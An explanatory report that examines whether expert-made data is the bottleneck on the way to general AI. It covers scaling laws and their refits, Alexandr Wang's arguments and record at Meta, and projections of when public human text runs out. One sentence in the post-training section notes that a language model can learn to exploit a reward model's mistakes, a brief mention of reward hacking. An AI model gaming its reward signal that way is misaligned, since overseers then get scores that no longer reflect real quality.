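# Is expert human data the bottleneck on the way to general AI?

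## What goes into a frontier model, and when does one input limit the rest?

General AI (AGI) means an AI system that can do most of the cognitive work that people do. The large AI companies are trying to reach it with language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. Further training turns these programs into assistants that can answer questions, write software or work through a long task on a computer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. People disagree about what holds them back. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in a 2024 ChinaTalk interview, *Scale’s Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, that the limit is a shortage of data, especially data made by experts. Others point to computing power or the need for better learning methods. Judging between these views requires knowing what goes into a model and what it would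 mean for one ingredient to hold back the others.

### The three inputs

Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. It requires chips, electricity and time. Algorithms are the methods, including the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts it after each batch of examples, and the settings that keep a long run stable. Data is whatever the model learns from. These categories overlap. A program that filters out bad web pages is an algorithm, but it improves the data, and data written by another model takes compute to produce.

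In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure on a European Union form, OpenAI ticked the highest box for text, more than 10 trillion tokens. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word.) It also ticked the highest boxes for images, audio and video. The material came from the public web, partner companies, people's use of products such as ChatGPT, and synthetic data generated by OpenAI's earlier models. Under other sources, OpenAI adds that it worked with "experienced professionals" on data representing real office work. It gives no figure for this expert data, which is the input in dispute.

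### Pretraining and post-training

Most of the text goes into pretraining, the first phase. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the token that actually came next more probable. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that pretraining usually repeats these steps over 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much text as they use.

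Good prediction requires grammar, facts and some reasoning, so the model learns these as it learns to predict. It does not yet answer questions. In an example from Lambert, the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about who was governor of Florida that year and who was a senator from Arizona.

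Post-training makes this autocomplete useful. It needs far fewer examples than pre-training, and people shape those examples more directly. The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. That model had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in its extra training on human data, which Lambert puts at roughly 10,000 demonstrations and 100,000 comparisons.

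A demonstration is an answer that a person writes out in full. For example, if a prompt asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, a person writes the poem, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token in it.

For a comparison, the person only has to judge. Lambert's example gives two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One describes how air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones, the other is a vague remark about light, the atmosphere "and stuff", and the rater picks the first. The laboratory uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Under this scoring, the probability that a rater prefers the first of two answers is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first score minus the second. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The laboratory then trains the main model towards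 answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started, because the reward model only imitates the raters and the main model can learn to exploit its mistakes.

With a graded task, the person supplies a problem and a way to mark it. Suppose a program gives wrong dates in leap years, and an engineer writes tests that only a proper repair will pass. The model makes many attempts, and reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and score, adjusts it towards the ones that pass. Nobody has to write the repair or rate the attempts. A single task can support thousands of attempts, so the number of human labels is a poor measure of how much training the human work made possible.

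All three remain in use. In its public notice on model training, Anthropic describes example answers for particular fields and reviewers who evaluate several responses to the same prompt. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists crowd workers who choose between answers.

### A formula for the first phase

How much does each input contribute? For pretraining there is a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted the results with

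L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the finished model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. A model that always had to choose among seven equally likely tokens would have a loss of about 1.95. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to its limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants are fitted to data, not derived from theory. Compute has no separate variable because training takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs.

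The formula changed how laboratories spent their money. Earlier work had advised anyone with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. This led to models like DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, including by more than seven points on the exam-style benchmark MMLU.

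Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 2022 paper gives the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and dividing 406.4 by that gives a model-size term of 0.083. For the data term, 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, and dividing 410.7 by that gives 0.163. An infinitely large model trained on the same text could therefore lower the loss by at most 0.083. Reducing the larger data term would require more text.

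In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read the data points off a chart in the 2022 paper and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the model-size term barely changes, at 0.081, while the data term falls by more than half, to 0.075.

The refit is the better guide. The refitting team traced the difference to two faults. The original fitting program stopped before it reached the best values, which was the more serious fault and which the original team confirmed. The original paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, a difference that matters at trillions of tokens. The 2022 constants were already suspect because they imply that about 70 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a compute budget, while the same paper's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio Chinchilla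 actually had. The refit also gives about 20.

| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 2022, as printed | 2022, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a perfect predictor (E) | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Model-size term | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Saved by doubling parameters | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
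| Saved by doubling tokens | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

### The marginal test

The last two rows of the table bear on bottlenecks. An input is the bottleneck if increasing it alone would raise capability more than increasing any other input alone. Doubling Chinchilla's parameters takes the same compute as doubling its tokens, so the two changes can be compared fairly. Doubling the tokens helps much more under the constants printed in 2022, but the two changes help equally under the refitted constants.

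Someone who can spend compute on either a larger model or more text will keep shifting it until the last unit yields the same improvement either way. In a well-planned run, neither model size nor text should therefore be the bottleneck, and the total compute budget limits the result. Gopher was badly planned by this standard, and both fits agree that text was its tighter limit. Doubling its text would have lowered its loss by 0.044 according to the printed constants and 0.030 according to the refit, while doubling its parameters would have lowered it by 0.011 according to either. The choice of fit changes which input appears to be the bottleneck only for models that are close to balanced, but competent laboratories aim for that balance.

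The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by as much as 15%, repeated the analysis with each reading, and got about 20 every time. Long-range forecasts from scaling curves are much less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, searched for curves that match the runs at least as well as the standard fit, and extended these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the set, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of that spread comes from poor fitting, which better software can fix, but on artificial data two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a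 factor of 75.

The shape of the formula is also open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different one, with smaller prediction errors than Chinchilla's in most of its comparisons. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that differences in set-up and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. A single fitted curve is therefore weak evidence that data, or compute, will be the limiting input at a hundred times today's scale.

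*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of 20 minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, but companies often have other aims. Many train small models on far more text than the rule recommends because small models are cheaper to run. These companies will run short of text sooner than one that wants the lowest loss for its training budget.

The table has a larger limitation as evidence about general AI. The marginal test concerns capability, but the formula predicts only loss. The formula also covers only pretraining and has no variables for demonstrations, comparisons or graded tasks. The marginal test can be applied to post-training too, but that requires separate experiments.

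### Important inputs, scarce inputs and expensive ones

People often call data the bottleneck when they mean that it is important. A model can't be built without text or without chips, so knowing that an input is necessary doesn't show whether the next dollar should go to it. Even if better data turned out to explain most of the progress of the past five years, the next batch might still add less than the next data centre.

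Some inputs are scarce because the supply is limited, and others because they are expensive. The stock of published text is fixed at any moment and grows slowly. Expert-made data is mostly just expensive, and a laboratory that wants a thousand more afternoons of a tax lawyer's time can have them if it pays enough. For inputs with a price, comparing the improvement from the next dollar spent on each can be more useful than comparing the effect of doubling each, since doubling a data centre costs far more than doubling a small set of demonstrations. By that measure, an input can be the bottleneck while its price is high and stop being one when the price falls, even if the way models learn hasn't changed.

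### How other inputs fill the gap

A shortage of one input matters less when something else can replace it. The formula allows for some substitution, because a larger model can make up for less text. With the refit constants, we can calculate how large a model would need to be to match Chinchilla's loss with less data.

| Training text | Parameters needed | Compute, relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
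| 1.4 trillion tokens | 70 billion | 1 |
| 700 billion | 170 billion | 1.2 |
| 350 billion | about 1 trillion | 3.7 |
| 175 billion | no size is enough | – |

Making up for the loss of half the text takes a fifth more compute, which is manageable. With the constants printed in 2022, it would take two and a half times as much compute, which again shows how much the estimate depends on the fit. Losing three quarters of the text would be a serious burden. With only an eighth of the text left, the data term grows by 0.086, more than the whole model-size term of 0.081, so even an infinitely large model could not close the gap. More compute can therefore make up for a moderate shortage of text, but not a severe one. These figures extrapolate the curve well beyond the models it was fitted to, so the exact point where the limit falls should be treated as approximate.

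That limit is not final either, because it assumes the training methods of 2022 and that every token is new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that laws of this kind do not distinguish a trillion new tokens from a smaller text that the model is trained on several times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied repeated text in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%, so they asked what a laboratory should do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute.

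Kim and colleagues gave their models 200 million tokens of web text. Repeating the text and enlarging the model helped at first, but then the models fitted the training text so closely that they got worse at predicting anything else. A standard remedy called weight decay, which penalizes large parameter values, worked when they made it 30 times stronger than usual. The loss then kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions did better still. Three models of 300 million parameters each got below that floor, and more models and better settings lowered the estimated floor to 3.27. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match all the methods combined. A single small model trained on the outputs of eight models kept 83% of the improvement.

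The experiment used very little text. GPT-6 Astra's text is at least 50,000 times larger. The figure of 5.17 compares estimated floors that only unlimited compute would reach. Kim and colleagues expect the gain to persist with more text, but that is an extrapolation. The direction of the result is more convincing than the number. The result also shows the effect of better algorithms, because the new recipe let extra compute substitute for text, whereas extra compute soon stopped helping under the old one.

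Something similar may have happened across the whole industry. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the limited supply of good internet text held back progress in 2025, while new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace. If that is right, steady progress is weak evidence that no input was scarce, because laboratories may have found a way around the shortage.

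### Quantity, quality and coverage

D is only a count of tokens, so it treats all text as alike. Forethought divides data shortages into shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A shortage of quantity means that the laboratory needs more of a kind of data it already has, such as encyclopedia articles or coding tasks at the same level of difficulty. A shortage of quality means that the data shows the right skills at too low a level. Adding experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematical problems might fix this, as might filtering out the worst data. A shortage of coverage means that the data does not contain the skill at all. For example, a laboratory may have thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of how an analyst builds one, including the order of the steps, the checks and the changes made along the way.

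These shortages interact. Besiroglu and colleagues mention another team's finding that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as text quality improves, so higher quality makes up for some missing quantity. It is much less clear that quantity can make up for missing coverage. Another ten thousand finished spreadsheets would still omit the steps taken to make them, so they would help a model learn those steps only if it could work them out from the results.

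The three shortages can also bind at different times, and in different places at the same time. In Forethought's view, limits on quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. It treats the automation of AI research separately, and there it worries about coverage, because there is plenty of code to learn from but very little that shows good judgement about which experiment to run next. Evidence about one shortage does not establish whether the others exist. Laboratories could run out of fresh web text and still gain almost nothing from expert demonstrations, and a laboratory with more web text than it can afford to train on could still lack any record of how an accountant closes the books. Wang's argument is mostly about coverage. His example is a financial analyst whose spreadsheets anyone can obtain but whose reasoning nobody wrote down.

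## What exactly did Alexandr Wang claim?

Wang made his case in a blog post and a series of interviews between May and September 2024. He never wrote it up as one argument, and his versions of it ranged from one that hardly anyone would dispute to one that implies laboratories should move money from chips to experts.

### From road signs to reasoning

Wang believed in the importance of data before today's language models existed. As a student at MIT, he wanted a program that could read emotions from photographs of faces. In *An Interview with Scale AI CEO Alex Wang About the Data Pillar* (Thompson, 2024), he said he took the tutorial code for a different image-recognition task and swapped in his own pictures. Twelve hours later he had a network that beat the other methods on the problem. Since he had changed nothing else, he concluded that the data was doing the programming. The story supports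 a narrower claim, that data determines what task a network learns. He had kept the code and chips fixed, so he could not tell whether changing the data, the code or the chips would have improved the result most.

He dropped out in 2016, at 19, and founded Scale AI with Lucy Guo. He told Goldman (2024), in *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation*, that companies such as OpenAI were already working on algorithms and Nvidia on computing power, but nobody was working on data. His first customers built self-driving cars, and Scale's contractors marked pedestrians, cyclists and construction signs in camera images and laser scans. In 2019 the company joined OpenAI's early experiments in training a language model, GPT-2, on human preferences. It took on military and other government work in 2020. By May 2024 generative AI accounted for 90% of its business.

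Scale had also changed its workforce. It had relied on tens of thousands of gig workers in Africa and Asia, and drew criticism for paying them little and often late. Now it was recruiting scientists with doctorates, lawyers, accountants and poets. Wang put the number of people doing expert work at about 100,000. He was arguing that AI needed experts just after his own company had shifted to recruiting them.

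### The argument in six premises

Wang's blog post of 21 May, *Scale's Series F* (2024), announced that Scale had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $13.8 billion. In it, he promised an abundance of "frontier data", his term for expert-made data at the edge of what models can do, and said it would "pave our road to AGI". Scale AI's press release said, "We should not be data-constrained in getting to GPT-10", which would be six model generations after GPT-4.

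Wang explained his reasoning in a series of interviews. No Priors' *The Data Foundry for AI with Alexandr Wang from Scale* (2024) appeared the next day, and 20VC's *Scale's Alex Wang on Why Data Not Compute is the Bottleneck* (2024) and Thompson's interview followed in June. Wang also spoke to ChinaTalk, and in September to an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a conversation that George and Wang (2024) published as *Unlocking AI's Future*. Together, the interviews contain six premises.

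1. Progress needs data to grow along with compute. Wang told ChinaTalk that AI had advanced on three exponential curves, one each for compute, data and algorithms. His blog post adds that scaling laws imply an exponentially growing need for data as models get bigger.
2. Laboratories have nearly used up the public text. In a remark to the Financial Times that AIwire's *Can Scale Become the ‘Data Foundry’ for AI?* (2024) reprints, Wang said that the easy internet data was gone and that more Reddit comments would not improve the models. He told Thompson that even a laboratory that trained on everything people had written, junk included, would run out by 2027 or 2028.
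3. A capability needs data that displays it. For any situation in which a model should do well, he said on 20VC, "we need to have data of that situation".
4. Nobody recorded the data for reasoning and agent work. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps.) A person who looks something up, writes a short script and charts the result will switch between tools, hit errors and think again. Wang told George that the models of 2024 were very bad at this, and that the internet held no store of examples to teach them.
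5. Synthetic data gives only a one-time gain. It might triple the data a laboratory already has, he told ChinaTalk, but after that it repeats itself.
6. Experts must therefore produce the missing data. This includes written-out reasoning, corrections to a model's drafts, and RL environments, which are tasks packaged with the software, tools and grader that a model needs to practise them.

Wang favoured combining synthetic data with expert work. In what he called hybrid data, a model writes a first draft and an expert criticises and edits it. He objected to the idea that models could supply all the data themselves. He told Thompson that one model's output can bring another up to the same level but cannot take the best model further.

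### Which premises the conclusion needs

The list contains two arguments. The quantity argument is that bigger models need more text, but the public supply is running out and models cannot write enough of their own. The coverage argument is that models lack certain skills because nobody has written down how people use them.

The need for more data is not in itself a reason to use experts, because they write too slowly to supply enough. If all 100,000 of Scale's experts wrote 500 words an hour, full time, for a year, they would produce about 130 billion tokens, less than 3% of the 5 trillion that Lambert gives as the low end for pretraining. Wang himself looked to private archives for larger quantities. He pointed out on No Priors that JPMorgan held 150 petabytes of private data, whereas GPT-4 had trained on less than one. He also conceded on 20VC that mining such archives would bring a one-time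 benefit.

So Wang's conclusion has to rest on the coverage argument, which doesn't depend on the data wall. If the public web doubled in size, it would still contain very little about how a financial analyst thinks. Whether text is running out therefore matters little to his case for experts.

The case for expert data as the bottleneck depends most on the premise that a model needs data displaying a capability in order to learn it. Wang defended an extreme version of this premise on the podcast No Priors. He said the path to general AI would look more like curing cancer than developing a vaccine. A vaccine is one discovery that protects against a whole disease, while each cancer has to be solved separately. He expected learning one skill to help little with the next, so every area would need its own cycle of collecting data, training and testing. When a host asked at what point human expertise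 would stop adding anything, he said it never would. He argued that people pursue goals over very long periods, and that models could learn to do this only from data that people supply.

If Wang is right that training in one skill carries over little to others, the demand for experts grows with the enormous number of skills that general AI must have. If he is wrong, a modest amount of expert data in a few fields might be enough. In the 20VC discussion, he acknowledged the possibility of a breakthrough in general reasoning that would remove the need to supply data for each situation. The argument for a data foundry thus depends on how well models generalise, which experiments can test.

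RL environments complicate Wang's claim because, like any graded task, an environment need not contain anyone's solution. If the training succeeds, the model can find its own way to a sound spreadsheet, and nobody has to record the analyst's thinking. Wang replied that experts still have to build the environments. That may be true, but it changes the missing ingredient from a record of how experts think to anything they make that is useful for training, including tests and marking schemes. This broader claim is easier to defend, partly because so much counts as data.

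### A necessary input or the limiting one?

If all six premises are true, general AI needs expert data as well as compute and algorithms. This is the weak reading of Wang's claim. On the strong reading, expert data is the limiting input, meaning that adding more of it would raise capability more than adding more of anything else. The premises cannot establish the strong reading, because none of them compares data with the other inputs.

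Wang called data the bottleneck but also said that progress depended on compute and algorithms, sometimes in the same conversation. He told ChinaTalk that "we are fundamentally bottlenecked by the production of frontier data", and later that compute, data and algorithms all had to rise together. He told Thompson that frontier data was the biggest barrier to AI progress "today". By September he was telling George that algorithms needed a lot of innovation and that research was about to matter much more. The phrase "single largest bottleneck" comes from 20VC's list of questions for the episode.

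He did offer some evidence for the strong reading. On 20VC he observed that no new model was dramatically better than GPT-4, even though labs were spending far more on compute. This observation was reasonable in June 2024, and it counts against the idea that compute alone was the limit. But it doesn't show that data was the limit, since better algorithms might equally have been missing.

He also described a dinner at which AI chief executives discussed whether they would run out of compute, power or data first, and the consensus was data. But the question left out algorithms, and the input that runs out first need not be the one that limits progress, because laboratories may be able to replace it or use it more efficiently. The answer is best read as a report of what the executives were worried about.

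The claims also cover different periods. A barrier "today" may be gone in two years, whereas the line about GPT-10 concerns all the development still to come. To show that data would remain the limit that long, Wang would need his claim about cancer and vaccines, that each new skill requires its own data.

### What a data foundry would be

A chip foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and the best known belongs to Taiwan's TSMC. Wang said the industry worries constantly about having enough foundries and should worry in the same way about its means of producing data. He also compared Scale to other firms in the chip business, telling Thompson that its ambition was to be "Nvidia for data".

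The comparison with a chip foundry is partly right. Scale's customers devised the methods for getting the most from experts' time, much as a chip designer draws the circuit, and Scale recruited, trained and checked the experts. Wang estimated that managing them was about 70% of the difficulty. Scale also kept each customer's methods from the others, as a foundry would. A laboratory that needed experts in hundreds of fields had good reason to hire a company that specialized in this work.

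The comparison does not hold for the products. A chip does one customer's calculations at a time, so a second customer needs a second chip, while a dataset can train any number of models and costs almost nothing to copy. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that this also makes a dataset much easier to steal than a factory. Wang agreed that the risk was serious and added that it applied to finished models too, since a model is also a file.

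A rival also doesn't have to steal anything, because distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, passes on much of what the first model learned from its experts. Wang had made a similar point to Thompson, saying that synthetic data helps to make a model good at something another model already does well. This is in tension with his statement on 20VC that data was one of the few sources of lasting competitive advantage. If distillation works well, a shortage of expert data mainly limits the leading laboratory, and the others can follow more cheaply.

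Chips are also general-purpose, so the same processor can train a model on law or chemistry. If skills carry over as little as Wang believed, expert data is specific to its field, and a data foundry would have to produce separate data for each one. Tax problems wouldn't help a model learn chemistry. Weaker generalisation therefore increases the need for data foundries but makes them less like chip foundries.

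### What Wang stood to gain

Scale sold the data that Wang said was missing. He expected its annual recurring revenue to reach $1.4 billion by the end of 2024, and he spoke openly about how much more it could earn if he was right. He told Thompson that Scale's revenue was then about 1% of Nvidia's because AI budgets went mostly on compute. If data was the biggest problem, he argued, spending would shift towards it, and even 5 or 10% of those budgets would mean spectacular growth for Scale.

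Wang's commercial interest is a reason for caution wherever listeners have to take his word for something, such as the mood at a private dinner or what his customers lacked. It doesn't affect whether his conclusion follows from his premises, and the premises about text, synthetic data and generalisation can be tested without relying on him. The interest may not have produced the belief, since by his own account he founded the company because he already thought data mattered. His remarks against his interest, including the concession about algorithms, deserve extra weight.

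### What he did at Meta

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and made Wang its first chief AI officer (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). He took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Jason Droege succeeded him at Scale, according to Contrary Research. Wang now had to divide a budget among all three inputs, so his choices are some evidence of which reading of the claim he acted on.

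*The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's investment in Scale as a way to hire Wang and the best people from Scale's evaluation team, although the price at first looks like an enormous bet on data. Wang also put talent first in a memo on what he would do in Mark Zuckerberg's place, which he sent Zuckerberg two days after they spoke by phone in April 2025. Zuckerberg recalled in an interview, described in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), that the memo's first principle was to have a small number of very able people and its second was to be willing to start again from scratch.

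The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes three "scaling axes", or ways to improve the model by using more resources: pretraining, reinforcement learning, and test-time reasoning, which lets a model think for longer before it answers. All three use compute, and data is not a separate axis.

Data selection appears instead as one of three things Meta changed when it rebuilt its pretraining, along with the model's architecture and the optimisation procedure. Meta then fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that the new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, to reach the same capabilities. That figure covers all three changes together, and *Life After Llama* says Meta did not disclose its training data and methods, so outsiders cannot work out how much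 of the reduction came from better data. The result does show that a laboratory under Wang could gain a great deal by using compute more efficiently.

Meta also worked with more than 1,000 physicians on training data about health, and Kahn notes that Muse Spark beat every rival on a hard health benchmark. That fits Wang's view of what experts can add, although nobody has published a version of the model trained without the physicians' data for comparison. Meta also found that as reinforcement learning went on, the model improved steadily on tasks it had not seen in training. This suggests that learning carries over between tasks more than Wang expected in 2024, at least when the tasks are related.

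Muse Spark's admitted weaknesses were coding and long tasks for agents, for which Wang had said the data did not exist. Meta was already organising to supply that data. In March 2026 it set up an applied AI engineering group under Maher Saba, which an internal memo called "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". In late May, according to Kan and colleagues, Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to this kind of group to make RL tasks and environments full time. This in-house workforce was more than half the size of Mercor's in full-time terms. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of expert data, logged about 2.5 million expert hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full time.

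Meta also began recording its employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements, and after protests it let them pause the tracker for 30 minutes at a time. Such recordings capture the steps between a request and a finished piece of work. Kan and colleagues explain that with thousands of recordings of people doing much the same task, a language model can draft a rubric, a list of criteria for marking the task, which a person then reviews and weights. This directly addresses Wang's complaint that nobody records how people work, and it leaves less for experts to do, since most of the raw material comes from people doing their jobs.

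Meta's spending on compute was far larger. Witman reports that the company expected capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion the year before. Kan and colleagues mention an RL start-up that pays its software engineers more than $400,000 a year. As a rough comparison, 3,000 engineers at that rate would cost about $1.2 billion, just under 1% of Meta's capital spending. This leaves out data that Meta buys from other companies, and the capital spending includes some chips used for advertising, but the share is still far below the 5 or 10% that Wang had hoped for.

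This conduct fits the weak reading. Someone who believed the next billion dollars would do more good in data than in chips should have been moving money from chips to data, unless good tasks were so hard to make that more money could not speed up the work. The evidence is limited, because Wang did not set Meta's budget alone. Kahn reports that Saba answers to Meta's chief technology officer, not Wang, so Wang may not have controlled even the data engine. Still, Meta's 3,000 engineers are hard to explain unless the company thought expert-made tasks were well worth having.

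Wang's later remarks put less stress on data. According to BestHub's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, he argued in 2026 that the industry was splitting into companies with enough compute to train frontier models and companies that have to build on other people's. Summify's notes on a talk he gave while at Meta report him saying that the bottleneck has moved from what models can do to spreading the technology around the world. In *Muse Wonder*, an October 2026 episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, he and Zuckerberg discussed the laboratory's first model that Meta considers frontier-class. When the host asked whether Meta's huge stock of images and video gave it an advantage, Zuckerberg called the data "very helpful". Wang agreed, but added that a lot of it came down to focus. His interests had changed with his job, so his new emphasis on compute calls for the same caution as his old emphasis on data.

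## Is the supply of human text running out?

Wang expected even the least selective laboratory to run out of human text by 2027 or 2028. This problem is usually called the data wall, the point at which training has used nearly all the good public human text and people write too little each year to supply a much larger training run. Nobody disputes that the stock is finite, but people disagree about when laboratories will reach the wall and how much it will hinder them.

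### How large is the stock?

The standard estimate comes from the research institute Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) projected that laboratories would use up high-quality text by 2024. A revision under the same title (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the date to 2028.

The revised count starts from Google's index of the web, which Villalobos and colleagues put at about 250 billion pages. An average page holds around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. All three inputs are uncertain, especially the size of the index, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages. Simulating the whole range gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

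Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or near-copies. In one experiment cited in the revised paper, a model did best when trained on only the best tenth of the raw crawl, and adding the rest was no better than repeating that tenth. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 10 to 40% of the text is usable. They also allowed for training on the same text several times, which earlier experiments suggested could make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. They lowered the upper figure to 5 because going further would take an impractical number of passes.

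The result is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure includes an allowance for repetition. The amount of distinct good text is roughly 100 trillion tokens, a fifth of the 510 trillion. Will DePue writes in *A Stargate for Data* (2026) that there are only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text, which on this reading is about three times too high. Multiplying the 300 trillion by a number of passes counts the repetition twice.

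Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, reaching around 10 trillion tokens. They averaged this trend with a projection based on compute, and project that training sets will be as large as the stock of human text in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

### Why the first forecast failed

The 2022 version estimated the supply of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that good text was an even mix of web pages and curated material such as books and scientific papers. Later work found that carefully filtered web text trains better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that models can train usefully on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five.

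Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, 50% more than the first forecast's estimated total. That forecast was wrong because its definition of good enough text was too narrow. The second could be wrong for the same reason, since its estimate of the usable share also depends on the filters in use when it was made.

### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

If training sets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest would have reached 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. The published figures are lower. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot, gives 15.5 trillion. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Moonshot trained the next version, K2.5, on about 15 trillion more, some of which were not text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens and reports training its largest model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion.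 Smaller developers used less. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 8.2 trillion and *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion.

The largest of these sets grew 2.2-fold in the two years from Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4, or about 1.5-fold a year. That may understate growth at the frontier, because OpenAI disclosed only that GPT-6 Astra's text exceeds 10 trillion tokens. The total could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion.

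DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens from a corpus of 32 trillion. That is about one pass, so the largest published run had no need to repeat its corpus. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so it was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, compared with the 20 that minimise loss for a given compute budget. The comparison is rough because the rule of 20 comes from models that use all their parameters on every token. Still, a company short of text could have trained a larger model on less of it.

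### Counting the years

If a training set grows by the same factor each year, it will reach the size of a fixed stock of text in log(stock ÷ current size) ÷ log(yearly growth factor) years. The table starts in mid-2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens.

| Stock | Growth of 2.4× a year | Growth of 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion distinct tokens, one pass | 1.3 years (late 2027) | 2.7 years (early 2029) |
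| 300 trillion, Epoch's adjusted figure | 2.5 years (about the end of 2028) | 5.4 years (late 2031) |
| 100 trillion distinct tokens, four passes at full value | 2.8 years (spring 2029) | 6.2 years (2032) |

Repeating the text four times therefore delays the date it runs out by 1.6 years at the faster rate and 3.4 years at the slower one. Epoch's interval for the stock of text on the web spans a factor of ten, but at the faster rate that shifts the date by only 2.6 years. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web grows by 0 to 10% a year, and growth of 5% would delay the middle date in the fast column by only about two months.

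An estimate based on compute gives a similar answer. The revised paper estimates that training a model on the whole adjusted stock, with the best balance of model size and text, would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOPs. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run, and finds that training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold increase would take just under three years from Grok 4's release in July 2025, so it would be reached in 2028.

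These dates depend on a laboratory having access to everything Google has indexed. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open datasets, holds about 130 trillion raw tokens by Epoch's estimate. A fifth of that is 26 trillion, less than DeepSeek's corpus, so a developer that relied on Common Crawl alone could already have run out of text.

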